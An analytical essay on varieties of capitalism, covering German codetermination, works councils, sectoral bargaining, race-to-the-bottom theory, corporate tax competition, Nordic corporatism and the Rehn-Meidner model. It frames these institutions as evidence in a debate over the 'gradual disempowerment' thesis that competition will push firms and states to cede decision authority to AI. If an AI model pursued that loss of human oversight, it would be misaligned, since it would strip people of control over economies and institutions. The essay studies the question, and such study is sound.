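# Varieties of capitalism under globalization, and what their persistence implies for AI delegation

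## The dispute and the institutions it is about

Varieties of capitalism is a field of comparative political economy in which researchers study why rich market economies organize work, finance and training differently, and whether international competition reduces those differences. Germany and the Nordic countries are its best-known examples of economies where employees have a say in running firms and collective agreements set much of the pay. In the United States, the usual contrast, managers answer mainly to shareholders and few private-sector workers have a union contract. These differences have recently become evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence.

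On one side of that argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI takes over the work people now do in them. They expect decision-makers at every level to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." For firms, this pressure comes from ordinary competition. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment or supply chains, a company that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that cedes control, and may eventually be unable to compete at all.

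The other side points to the history of labour institutions. Codetermination, the legal right of employees to take part in running a firm, and strong protection against dismissal also looked like competitive disadvantages that many foreign rivals did not face. Critics expected trade competition to destroy both, yet German employees still elect half the supervisory board in the largest companies. This side argues that if competition did not force Germany to give up these institutions, it need not force firms and states to delegate to AI whatever they can.

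The dispute is about AI delegation, which means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems. Delegation comes in degrees. A purchasing manager who asks a model to forecast demand is using a tool, while a firm that lets the model choose suppliers and place orders without review has given it authority to decide. Kulveit and colleagues predict that competition will push firms to hand over that authority. A firm could use AI in every department and still keep people in charge of the decisions, so adoption figures alone cannot settle the dispute.

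Social scientists have predicted this kind of levelling before. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers argued that industrial societies would grow more alike whatever their starting points, because of technology more than trade. They thought industrial technology required much the same skills, organizations and workplace rules everywhere. In *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Hall and Soskice asked whether technological progress and the competitive pressures of globalization would together bring convergence, a decline in the differences between countries.

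Codetermination also had critics. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers would turn the firm's assets into consumption and that private investors would become reluctant to supply capital (quoted in Jäger and Schoefer 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Their forecast concerns investors and would apply even in a country with no foreign trade, so testing it is different from testing the claim about foreign competition.

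### Seats on the supervisory board

Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives, and employees hold seats on it by law.

Employees' share of supervisory board seats depends on the size of the company. The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) reserves one third of the seats for employee representatives in companies with more than 500 employees. A limited liability company of that size must set up a supervisory board for this purpose. Smaller stock corporations are also covered if they registered before 10 August 1994 and are not family-owned. Those registered on or after that date are exempt, and economists later used this cut-off as a natural experiment.

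The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) raises the employees' share of seats to one half in companies with more than 2,000 employees. Each side has six members in companies with up to 10,000 employees, eight in those with up to 20,000 and ten in larger ones. Unions nominate the candidates for two or three of the employee seats. Another goes to a member of the executive staff, a category that includes managers with the power to hire and fire.

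A board with equal numbers on each side can deadlock, and the 1976 Act resolves deadlocks in the shareholders' favour. The board first tries to elect a chair by a two-thirds majority of all its members. If that fails, the shareholder members choose the chair and the employee members choose the vice-chair. When a vote ends in a tie, the board votes again on the same subject. If the second vote also ties, the chair has a casting vote, which the vice-chair never has. If a board of twelve splits six to six twice, the shareholder side therefore wins by seven votes to six.

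Choosing executives takes longer but can also be decided by the chair's casting vote. An appointment first needs two thirds of the members' votes. If it falls short, a committee of four, normally two from each side, has a month to propose a candidate, after which a simple majority of the members is enough. The chair gets a casting vote only if that vote also fails. Employee members who act together can delay a decision and demand reasons for it, but they cannot block it if the shareholder members are united.

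German law also contains a stronger version of codetermination. In 1947 the coal and steel industries introduced boards with equal representation, with the approval of British officials in the Ruhr and against the opposition of employers, according to GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents. After the Federal Republic was founded in 1949, employers sought a law to abolish the model, and unions wanted to extend it to every industry. Parliament wrote it into law for coal and steel in 1951. The rule applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees, and a neutral member breaks ties, according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Employers in these industries, at least, did not choose codetermination for its profitability.

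The 1976 Act has been stable by comparison. The Federal Constitutional Court held in March 1979 that its rules on board seats and on the appointment of executives were compatible with the constitution, and the chair still has the casting vote. In 2026, the Act's fiftieth year, IG Metall demanded an end to the casting vote and a lower threshold of 1,000 employees.

### Works councils

A works council is a body that the employees of a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) provides for one in every establishment with at least five permanent employees, but no authority sets it up. In a company with no council anywhere, three employees or a union with members on the site can call the meeting that starts the election. According to Jäger and Schoefer, about 40 percent of German workers have a council.

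The council cannot call a strike over wages. It also has to leave pay levels to the unions, because its agreements with the employer may not cover pay or conditions that collective agreements set or normally set. The only exception is when the collective agreement expressly allows it. The council's rights concern how the workplace is run, and they vary considerably in strength.

| Matter | What the employer must do | If the two sides disagree |
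|---|---|---|
| Daily working hours, leave schedules, devices that monitor staff, methods of calculating pay | Obtain the council's agreement | A conciliation committee decides, and its award replaces the agreement |
| Hiring, grading and transfers, in companies with more than 20 employees | Obtain the council's consent, which it may refuse only on listed grounds | The employer can ask the labour court to override the refusal |
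| Dismissal | Consult the council first; a dismissal without consultation is void | The employer may still dismiss, but if the council objected on listed grounds, an employee who sues can normally stay in the job until the final judgment |
| Closures, large staff cuts and entirely new working methods, in companies with more than 20 employees | Inform and consult the council | The employer may go ahead after attempting an agreement; the conciliation committee can impose a compensation plan |
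| Planned use of AI in working procedures | Inform and consult the council | The employer decides |

Much of the council's strength comes from the conciliation committee. If the two sides cannot agree on its chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair votes only after a first vote ends in a tie. An outsider can therefore decide a dispute over shift times, whereas on the supervisory board the deciding vote belongs to a chair whom the shareholders can choose alone. *The German Model of Industrial Relations* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) suggests that works councils may have more effect than board seats, because the councils have substantive powers of their own and shareholders can outvote the employees on the board.

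The committee must not impose a compensation plan that places an unreasonable financial burden on the company. If the employer is only cutting staff, the committee can impose a plan only when the cuts are large. In an establishment with more than 500 employees, that means at least a tenth of the workforce and no fewer than 60 people. The council can make a closure slower and more expensive but cannot forbid it.

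The *Works Constitution Act* now also mentions AI by name. In addition to the employer's duty to inform and consult the council, the Act lets a council that has to assess an AI system call in an expert without first showing that it needs one. Guidelines for selecting whom to hire, transfer or dismiss require the council's approval even when the employer uses AI to draft them. These provisions do not give the council a veto over AI as such, but a system that monitors employees' behaviour or performance falls under the council's much stronger right of co-decision over monitoring devices.

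### Bargaining by industry

Wage floors come mostly from agreements that a union and an employer association negotiate for a whole industry in one region, such as metalworking in Baden-Württemberg. The parties usually renegotiate pay every year or two, setting minimum rates by skill, occupation and experience. Any employer may pay more. Longer-running agreements cover holidays, sick leave and overtime. One region often settles first, and the others copy its terms with local adjustments. The government mostly stays out, under a principle of bargaining autonomy that dates from 1918.

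An employer comes under such an agreement by joining the association that signed it. It can leave the association, but the current agreement continues to protect its existing staff until the agreement expires. Single employers may also sign their own agreements, as Eurofound's *Collective agreement act celebrates its 50th anniversary* notes, and a growing number of associations offer membership without the wage agreement. The Labour Ministry can extend an agreement to every firm in an industry and region, but it needs the support of a committee of unions and employers, and it does so less often than it once did. In France such extensions are frequent, and coverage is close to compulsory.

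Employers still have reasons to join the association. While an agreement is in force, the union may not strike over anything the agreement covers. The association also provides strike insurance, legal advice and lobbying. Large firms that stay out may face pressure from the union. In 2022, workers at Tesla's new factory near Berlin complained that they were paid less than workers at nearby manufacturers covered by sectoral agreements, and the local branch of IG Metall began a public campaign for negotiations.

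A firm that has joined normally applies the terms to its whole workforce, partly to give its employees less reason to join the union. Bargaining coverage, the share of employees whose pay and conditions a collective agreement sets, can therefore be much higher than union membership. In 2020 about 52 percent of German workers were covered, down from about 70 percent in the mid-1990s, but only 15 percent belonged to a union. Jäger and colleagues report that a further 20 percent worked for employers who used an agreement as a guide but remained free to depart from it.

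### The Nordic and American contrasts

The Nordic countries achieve higher coverage with less reliance on statute. In Sweden, very high union membership and pressure on employers to sign make agreements almost unavoidable. A German employer who dislikes the terms can resign from the employers' association, but a Swedish employer would still have to deal with a union to which most of its staff probably belong. Workers in Denmark, Sweden and Finland have another reason to join because unions there also administer social insurance, which the state does in Germany. Nordic governments, unlike Germany's, take an active part in industrial relations alongside unions and employers.

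Finland introduced a statutory right to employee representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees, but left each firm and its workforce to negotiate the form. Jäger and Schoefer describe the usual result as information sharing and a softer form of employee voice than German law provides.

In the United States, unions bargain employer by employer. The workers in a plant or other bargaining unit vote on whether to unionize, and the resulting contract applies only to that unit. The share of workers covered by a union contract is therefore nearly the same as the share who belong to a union, and in 2021 both were about 6 percent in the private sector. An employer whose workers organize may take on costs that its competitors avoid, so it has a strong reason to resist, whereas a German sectoral agreement sets the same wage floor for every competitor in the association. American firms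 also cannot easily set up German-style works councils, because the provisions Congress wrote to prevent employer-dominated unions effectively rule out such bodies.

### Coordinated and liberal market economies

Hall and Soskice organized such contrasts into a general scheme that starts from the firm. Every firm has to coordinate with others in five areas: bargaining over pay and working conditions, vocational training, access to finance, dealings with suppliers and other companies, and the cooperation of its own employees. In a liberal market economy (LME), such as the standard case of the United States, firms do this mainly through competitive markets, formal contracts and internal hierarchy. In a coordinated market economy (CME), firms rely heavily on non-market coordination through associations, long-term relationships and negotiation. Germany is the standard case, and scholars usually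 also count the Nordic countries as CMEs. The two types are ends of a spectrum, and markets and hierarchies matter in both.

Hall and Soskice illustrate the difference with data that Michael Knetter published in 1989. When a rising exchange rate made their goods more expensive abroad, British exporters tended to pass the increase on to customers and protect their profits. German exporters held their prices and accepted lower returns to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice trace the two responses to the institutions around the firms. A British company needed current profits to raise capital and fend off takeovers, and it could lay off workers if sales fell. A German company could raise capital on terms that depended less on current profits, but it found layoffs difficult, so falling sales were worse for it than lower profits.

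## How competition could make countries alike

In Hall and Soskice's example, British and German exporters responded differently to the same pressure, a rising exchange rate. Strong competition therefore does not always make firms or countries alike. Whether they become alike depends on what one compares and on how the pressure reaches the people who set the rules.

### What counts as convergence

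Countries can become more alike in their formal rules, in what firms do, or in the results for workers and owners. For example, only about 40 percent of German workers have a works council. If that share fell to 10 percent, German practice would become more like American practice even if the law stayed the same. Wages and inequality might not follow the same pattern, since many things besides works councils affect them.

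Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, study the policies that governments adopt rather than the effects of those policies, because governments are what react to foreign pressure. They warn that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of carrying it out. Evidence that labour laws have converged may therefore be weak evidence that workplaces have.

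A shrinking gap is also different from a common trend. Holzinger and Knill measure convergence as a fall in the standard deviation, which captures how far countries lie from their average. The average itself can rise or fall at the same time. Suppose that collective agreements cover 80 percent of employees in one country and 20 percent in another. Several things could happen next:

| Later coverage | Average | Gap | Interpretation |
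|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 60 points | Lasting difference |
| 65% and 5% | 35% | 60 points | Common decline, no convergence |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 20 points | Convergence around the old average |
| 45% and 15% | 30% | 30 points | Convergence towards the bottom |
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 70 points | Divergence, with a lower average |

If coverage falls from 80 to 65 percent in one country and from 20 to 5 percent in another, the gap between them stays at 60 points. But the higher rate goes from four times the lower one to thirteen times, so whether the countries have grown further apart depends on the measure. Someone who looks only at the high-coverage country might wrongly conclude that it is turning into the other one.

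Convergence may also be limited to a small group. If a few countries settle on a rule far from everyone else's, they become more alike, but differences across the whole sample may grow.

### Four mechanisms

Competition can change a population of firms without changing the firms that survive. If ten firms compete and the four with the highest costs close, the average cost falls even if the other six haven't cut theirs. This elimination of less fit firms can change a country's practices while its laws stay the same. If German firms with works councils closed more often than firms without them, and employees in new firms did not elect councils, fewer workers would have one even if parliament did not amend the *Works Constitution Act*.

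Most firms try to change before they fail. Managers who see a rival undercutting them may copy its methods, and a government whose exporters are losing orders may loosen the rules they complain about. Deliberate adaptation requires people to notice the problem, find the right cause and have the power to act. A minister who wants to weaken dismissal protection has to get past unions, coalition partners and voters. Firms can also adapt to the same pressure in different ways. A German manufacturer facing cheap imports could cut wages, or it could switch to products that low-wage rivals cannot make. Hall and Soskice make a similar argument against the convergence view.

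Owners of capital can pressure a government long before any firm fails, by threatening to leave. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who doubts this argument, sets it out in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007). Capital goes where it earns the highest return. High corporate taxes and strict labour and environmental rules reduce that return, so investors move production to countries with weaker rules or import from them. Governments that fear losing investment and tax revenue then lower their own standards, until all countries have standards as weak as the weakest. If a government gives way as soon as a carmaker talks about building its next plant abroad, no plant moves, so a small number of relocations does not prove that the pressure was weak.

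Governments can copy each other without such a threat, and Holzinger and Knill list several reasons why they do. A widely adopted policy looks safe and can make a government appear legitimate. Ministers may fear being left behind or be short of time, and copying takes less work than analysis. A policy can spread this way even if it works no better than the one it replaces, so its popularity is not evidence that competition rewarded it.

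Policies can also become similar without competition. Holzinger and Knill compare governments that solve a shared problem independently to people opening umbrellas in the same rainstorm. An ageing population leads most governments to change their pension systems, though the new systems may differ greatly. Governments may also sign a treaty that commits them to common rules, or accept conditions in return for a loan. Finding that labour laws have become more alike therefore does not prove that competition was the cause.

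### The race to the bottom as a game

A simple game illustrates the argument about capital. Two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax labour rules. The numbers are invented and show how well each government thinks its country does, with A's result first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A is lax** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

Suppose countries A and B each choose between strict and lax labour rules. If B is strict, A gets 10 by being strict and 12 by being lax, because investment moves from B to A. If B is lax, A gets 5 by being strict and 7 by being lax. A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 7, although both would get 10 if they were strict. This can happen even if neither government likes weak labour rules. A mutual promise to stay strict would not help unless something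 enforced it, since each country could gain 2 by breaking it.

The result depends on how each country's rules affect the other. If capital could not cross the border, a strict country might get 10 and a lax one 7 whatever its neighbour did, so both would choose strict rules. Im and McLaren (2021) similarly ask whether governments have an incentive to choose weaker labour standards once globalization makes it easier to join global value chains, in which firms spread the stages of production over several countries. They argue that earlier research did not address this question precisely. Weak standards in an open economy do not prove a race to the bottom, because the government might have chosen them without globalization.

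Now suppose strict rules bring a benefit *b* to the country that has them, whatever the other country does. Workers with secure jobs might put more effort into learning skills that only their employer can use, for example, or voters might reward the government. Against a strict rival, a country now gets 10 + *b* with strict rules and 12 with lax ones. Against a lax rival, it gets 5 + *b* with strict rules and 7 with lax ones. Strict rules are better in both cases if *b* > 2, so above that value each country chooses them without needing a promise from the other.

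The race happens even with a smaller benefit. If *b* is 1, both countries still choose lax rules and get 7 each, although strict rules in both would now give them 11 each.

The benefit, *b*, may also differ between countries. If it is 3 in A and 0 in B, A stays strict and gets 8, while B chooses lax rules and gets 12. A would get only 7 if it copied B, so it has no reason to change even though B does better, and the difference between them can last under full competition. Much of the dispute about labour institutions is about how large *b* is compared with the gain from undercutting.

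### Why countries do not go out of business

A strict country that faces a lax one in this game gets a poor result but continues to exist, whereas a firm in that position might not survive. *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994) starts from this contrast and argues against the idea that nations compete as companies do. A corporation that cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders goes out of business. People may be unhappy with their country's economic performance, but the country has no such bottom line. States have disappeared through conquest, but trade does not eliminate them.

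A country can export even if it is worse than its trading partners at making everything. Suppose that a machine takes 10 hours of labour in country A and 40 in country B, while a bale of cloth takes 10 hours in A and 20 in B. If they trade one machine for one and a half bales, B gets a machine for 30 hours of work instead of 40, and A gets one and a half bales for 10 hours instead of 15. Each country gains by exporting what it makes relatively well, which economists call its comparative advantage. Because B is less productive, its wages at that price are a third of A's and its standard of living is lower, but it keeps an export industry.

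Much of this adjustment happens through exchange rates. If strict labour rules raise costs throughout an economy, foreigners buy fewer of its exports, and its currency tends to fall until those exports sell again. The country still bears the cost, because imports become more expensive and people's incomes buy less. Germany gave up its own currency for the euro in 1999, so its wages and prices have to adjust more, which usually takes longer. A cheaper currency also may not save an industry whose costs rise much more than those of other industries.

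Krugman checked how much purchasing power the United States had lost through trade. He compared the growth of output per hour with the growth of what that output could buy at import prices. The two grew by 1.85 and 1.87 percent a year from 1959 to 1973, and by 0.73 and 0.65 percent a year from 1973 to 1990. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power, and he reports similar results for Japan and the European Community. But American exports were only about 10 percent of output, and export prices matter far more to a small country that sells half of its output abroad.

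Krugman also rejected the comparison of countries to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Hardly any of Coca-Cola's sales go to Pepsi's workers, so one company's success tends to come at the other's expense. The large industrial countries are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in one can help the others.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, replied that countries do compete, above all in innovation. ITIF (2011) pointed to its own ranking, which put the United States last among 40 countries and regions for progress in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. The ranking shows that others were improving faster, but not that this made Americans poorer, which was Krugman's question. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* objects instead that policy-makers never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed. Their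 beliefs matter for convergence because a government that thinks of its country as a company might weaken labour rules even if trade did not require it.

Labour institutions can still harm an economy. Krugman himself found it persuasive that taxes, regulations and generous benefits had raised unemployment in Europe. But rules that discourage hiring would raise unemployment even in a country with no foreign competitors.

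### When policies converge

Holzinger and Knill call it regulatory competition when governments adjust their rules to each other under competitive pressure. They expect it to produce convergence only among market economies that are open to each other, and only in rules that affect traded goods and noticeably change the cost of producing them. They would not expect it to make bird protection laws converge, for example. They expect the effect to be stronger the more a country depends on trade.

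Competition can push countries toward stricter or looser rules, depending on whether the rules cover a product or how firms make it. A country with strict safety standards for cars can keep out cars that fail them, if trade law permits, which gives foreign manufacturers a reason to meet the stricter standard. But it normally cannot refuse a car on the grounds that the workers who built it had no works council. Holzinger and Knill therefore report a widely shared expectation that rules on production will converge at the level of the least strict country. Labour institutions govern production, so their survival under heavy trade is harder to explain than the survival of a strict food standard, unless they add little to firms' costs.

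Studies of actual policies have found less of a race to the bottom than this expectation implies. Drezner (2001), in *Globalization and Policy Convergence*, reviewed the literature on labour and environmental standards and concluded that globalization had not forced such a race. He also found that ideas had mattered as much as economic forces in determining where policies converged, and that governments that harmonized their rules had chosen to do so through an international organization. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, examined 24 countries between 1970 and 2000 and found that environmental policies did converge, but mainly because of international harmonization and communication between governments.

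Geoffrey Garrett reached a similar conclusion about economic policy in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. His *Global Markets and National Politics* (1998) argues that governments had strong political reasons to protect voters from the risks of open markets. Countries with large public sectors did not suffer capital flight or higher interest rates, as long as they raised the revenue to pay for those sectors. If Garrett is right, then in the game *b* was probably large, the gain from undercutting was small, or both.

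Governments have also found it hard to agree on common labour rules. In the essay for Cato Unbound, Drezner argues that this is because established rules are costly to change where many people have invested in them. Following the economist Albert Hirschman, he argues that people who cannot easily leave their occupation put more effort into politics. He therefore expects agreement to be least likely on land, labour and consumer products. He also thinks global rules need the support of the governments with the largest markets, which he identified as the United States and the European Union. The opposition that blocks a treaty on labour rules may also stop a government from weakening its own rules.

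Whether an agreement raises the average standard depends on its form. If governments agree on a minimum, countries below it have to raise their standards and countries above it can keep theirs, so the average goes up. If they agree on a single standard, strict countries have to lower theirs while lax ones raise theirs, and Holzinger and Knill expect the average to change very little.

### Corporate taxation

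Corporate tax fits the conditions for a race better than labour law does. The tax directly reduces the return on capital, and a multinational company can often move its profits without moving its factories, for example by assigning a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having its other subsidiaries pay royalties for using it. To avoid a works council, a company usually has to move or reorganize the work itself.

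According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), the average statutory corporate tax rate fell from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.5 percent in 2019. It was 21.2 percent in both 2020 and 2026. The statutory rate is the headline rate, including regional taxes. The averages cover the Inclusive Framework, a group of more than 140 jurisdictions that negotiate tax rules through the OECD.

Corporate tax rates have generally fallen, but they still differ widely, and most governments have kept theirs well above zero. In *OECD Reports Global Corporate Tax Rates Remain Around 21 Percent*, Asmadeus (2025) counts 26 jurisdictions with rates between 30 and 40 percent and 11 with no corporate tax.

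Corporate tax revenue did not fall with the rates. It rose from an average of 12.3 percent of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). In low-income jurisdictions it rose from 0.8 to 3.1 percent of GDP, close to the 3.6 percent that high-income jurisdictions collected. When the rate falls from 28 to 21.2 percent, taxable profits must grow by about a third relative to GDP to keep revenue at the same share of GDP. Governments may have partly achieved this by removing deductions, and profits may also have grown faster than the economy. The averages do not show how much revenue governments would have collected at the old rates.

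Countries may now compete less through headline tax rates and more through special tax breaks. In 2025, tax relief on research spending reduced the effective tax rate on research investment by an average of 34.8 percent. The OECD suggests that countries may offer some tax incentives because of pressure to attract mobile assets such as patents. Multinationals still report profits in places where they have few employees and little equipment, especially in investment hubs, although the mismatch is smaller than at its peak.

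In 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions responded by backing a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros. If a group pays less than the minimum in some country, that country can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect the difference under the income inclusion rule. If the home country does not either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. A government that taxes these groups at less than 15 percent may therefore just be giving revenue to another government.

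In the game, the minimum tax lowers the payoff of 12 that a country gets by undercutting a strict rival. Once that payoff falls below 10, a country does better by matching a strict rival's rules. But if a strict country still gets only 5 against a lax one, both countries may remain lax, because neither wants to be strict alone. The minimum tax therefore works better if each government expects enough others to apply it.

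According to figures from the Tax Foundation, an American research organization, 58 countries had adopted at least one of the three rules as of 2025, and 29 of them had adopted all three. By the end of 2026, Iceland was due to have the income inclusion rule and a domestic top-up tax, and Israel only a domestic top-up tax. The United States has not adopted the rules, and in January 2026 the Inclusive Framework agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Domestic top-up taxes still apply to these groups' foreign subsidiaries.

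The average tax rate had stopped falling by 2020, a year before the agreement and about four years before the first countries applied it. So the minimum tax itself cannot have started the pause, though governments that expected it may have had less reason to cut their rates further.

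## Corporatism in small open economies

Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands export a far larger share of their output than the United States does, yet their unions and employer associations still set pay for most of the workforce. This counts against the view that competition destroys labour institutions, since the damage should then be greatest in the countries that trade the most. In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein argued that exposure to the world economy had helped to create such institutions. He called the arrangement democratic corporatism, where corporatism means regular bargaining over wages and policy among the state, employer associations and unions.

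### Adjustment and compensation

Katzenstein compared seven small European states (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) with five large industrial countries across about two dozen areas of policy. A large country can shelter a failing industry behind tariffs for a while because its home market is big enough to support it. A small country has to import much of what it uses and export to pay for it, so tariffs raise its own exporters' costs and invite retaliation. Katzenstein found that the small states kept their markets open and let industries change with world demand. They also did more than the large states to compensate people hurt by these changes, above all through social spending.

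Bargaining between business and labour sustained both policies. A union has less reason to fight a plant closure if its members can count on benefits and retraining, and employers are more willing to accept the taxes that fund those benefits if they get wage restraint in return. In each small state, a few national organizations represented most of business and labour, so they could trade a concession on wages for one on taxes or pensions.

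Trade was only part of the reason for this cooperation. In *Small States and Small States Revisited*, Katzenstein (2003) writes that the perception of vulnerability mattered politically, and that small size was only shorthand for it. Domestic conflict had deeply divided these countries between the wars, but after the Depression, the Second World War and the experience or threat of Nazi occupation, their business and labour leaders came to see each other as partners. Katzenstein considers this ideology of social partnership his most important explanation and complains that no reviewer of his original book noticed it. The explanation is hard to test because the best evidence that leaders felt vulnerable is often that they cooperated.

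Labour's power under corporatist bargaining varied between countries. Katzenstein put Austria, with its nationalized industry, at the social end of a scale and Switzerland, where banks and exporters dominated, at the liberal end. Sweden was in the middle, with strong unions and internationally minded companies. Many scholars objected to calling Switzerland corporatist. If Katzenstein was right to include it, corporatism can survive in a country where business has most of the influence, so its survival alone does not show that workers kept their influence.

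The methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba criticized Katzenstein's book for leaving its causal claims unclear. Katzenstein conceded that adding countries such as Ireland or Finland would have allowed stronger conclusions about part of the argument, but he defended his choice of seven countries on the grounds that they were the only small capitalist states that had entered world markets early.

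Other critics thought the argument applied only to the prosperous 1950s and 1960s. In reply, Katzenstein compared small and large states on 48 indicators collected by the political scientist Jonas Pontusson and found that the small states did better on 42. Many of these measure social spending or equality, which a critic of corporatism would not accept as signs of success. The large states had higher GDP per person and faster growth from 1960 to 1990. The comparison is better evidence that corporatist countries could cope with competition than that corporatism made them richer.

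### Openness and the size of government

Economists and political scientists have tested a simpler version of the argument that leaves out bargaining and predicts only that more open economies have larger governments. Cameron (1978), in *The Expansion of the Public Economy*, compared five explanations for the growth of government revenue in 18 rich countries: economic growth, reliance on less visible taxes, party politics, the structure of government and exposure to trade. Cameron (2006) recalled that he first explained the growth by left-wing government, but the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland did not fit. The left had seldom governed the Netherlands, yet Dutch revenue had risen more than any other country's since 1960. All three were very open economies, and Cameron found a strong correlation between openness and the growth of the public sector.

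Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found the same correlation between openness and government size in poor countries as well as rich ones. He suggested that government spending works as insurance. When the world price of a country's main export collapses, private incomes fall, but teachers and nurses on the public payroll keep their jobs. If this is right, openness should matter most where trade is risky, and Rodrik found the strongest link in countries whose export prices moved most unpredictably relative to their import prices. In the working-paper version, openness had no significant positive effect of its own once he allowed its effect to vary with this risk.

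Country size could also explain the correlation. Alesina and Wacziarg (1997), in *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, showed that smaller countries both trade more and have larger public sectors relative to GDP. A small country spreads the fixed costs of government over fewer taxpayers, so it might have a large public sector even if trade posed no risk.

*The Causes of Welfare State Expansion* (Iversen and Cusack, 2000) disputes the assumption that trade makes workers' lives riskier. A country that sells to many foreign markets can be safer than one that depends on its domestic market, because the foreign markets do not all slump together. Iversen and Cusack measured how much annual growth in manufacturing output, employment and wages fluctuated in 16 rich countries between 1970 and 1993. Countries that exported more of their manufacturing output did not have larger fluctuations.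 Manufacturing was also no more volatile than private services, which are hardly traded internationally.

Their data reproduced Cameron's correlation, at about 0.6, but it disappeared when they controlled for other causes of spending, such as the number of dependants. They trace welfare spending to the decline of farming and manufacturing instead. These sectors employed about 60 percent of workers in the early 1960s and lost nearly half that share over the next three decades, mainly because of rising productivity and changing demand at home. A laid-off steelworker often could not use his skills in a service job, and voters in his position wanted social protection whether or not imports had closed the mill.

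A more recent test partly supports Rodrik. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (Farhad and Jetter, 2019) followed 143 countries from 2002 to 2016 and found no link between openness and government consumption after controlling for income, population, country and year. Among democracies, openness was associated with larger government when export prices were volatile, but at average volatility the estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Government consumption includes spending on goods, services and staff but excludes cash payments such as unemployment benefit, the most direct compensation for a lost job.

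Causation may also run from welfare states to trade. *The Compensation Hypothesis Revisited and Reversed* (2020) argues that people in countries with high taxes and small pay differences have a reason to support open markets, because trade lets them buy goods made with cheap labour elsewhere.

These findings weaken the claim that trade created large welfare states by making incomes unstable. They weaken Katzenstein's account less, since leaders can feel vulnerable to world markets even if factory jobs at home fluctuate no more than other jobs. But his seven countries had much in common besides trade, as Iversen and Cusack point out, and he offered no systematic evidence that openness leads to compensation in general.

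### The Rehn-Meidner model

Sweden's best-known policy of this kind used wage bargaining to speed up industrial change. Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, economists at LO, the confederation of Swedish blue-collar unions, designed it shortly after the Second World War. They wanted full employment without inflation, and equality without slower growth. *The Rehn-Meidner Model in Sweden* (Erixon, 2008) lists its instruments as tight fiscal and monetary policy, selective employment programmes and a "wage policy of solidarity", under which workers who did the same job received the same pay, however profitable their employer was.

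The effect is easiest to see with three invented firms that employ equal numbers of people. All figures are per worker.

| Firm | Output | Wage if each firm bargains alone | Profit | Common wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | 120 | 100 | 20 | 85 | 35 |
| Average | 100 | 85 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| Outdated | 80 | 70 | 10 | 85 | −5 |

When each firm bargains alone, the outdated firm survives by paying less. A common wage of 85 leaves the average wage unchanged but turns the outdated firm's profit into a loss, so it has to modernize or close. According to *The Swedish Model* (1986), advocates also expected this pressure to make existing firms cut waste. The modern firm's profit rises from 20 to 35, which gives it the money and a reason to expand. If the outdated firm closes and the modern one hires all its workers, average output rises from 100 to about 113.

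If nobody hires the displaced workers, the three groups together produce 220 instead of 300. Rehn and Meidner therefore relied on the state to move people into new jobs through retraining, help finding vacancies and relocation support. They also relied on tight budgets, because strong demand would have let the outdated firm raise its prices and stay open, and would have led the modern firm to bid up wages for scarce workers.

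Later economists worked out when this reasoning holds. Moene and Wallerstein (1997), in *Pay Inequality*, showed in a theoretical model that central bargaining which narrows pay differences can raise profits and bring more new plants into existence. Barth, Moene and Willumsen (2014), in *The Scandinavian model*, added that Scandinavian bargaining happens at two levels. A national agreement sets a basic wage, and local unions then negotiate a supplement. As in Germany, they may not strike while the agreement is in force, so their main threat is to work strictly to rule. In a simplified version of the model, the wage in a plant is

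*w* = *q* + *αξf*

where *q* is the basic wage, *f* is what a worker in that plant produces, *α* is the local union's bargaining power (between 0 and 1) and *ξ* is the share of normal effort that workers can withhold in a dispute. Suppose that *q* is 50, *α* is 0.5 and a new plant produces 200 per worker. If workers could withhold 80 percent of their effort, the wage would be 130 and the profit 70. If they can withhold only 20 percent, the wage is 70 and the profit 130. Higher profits attract investment in new plants, which need workers and so push up the basic wage. Eventually the oldest plants cannot pay it. Average wages can therefore rise even though unions hold back in the best plants.

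Scandinavian growth is consistent with this theory but does not prove it. Between 1930 and 2010, GDP per person grew by a factor of 6.0 in Sweden and 6.2 in Norway, compared with 4.9 in the United States. In Denmark, which has similar institutions, it grew by a factor of only 4.4. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries tend to catch up with the leader anyway.

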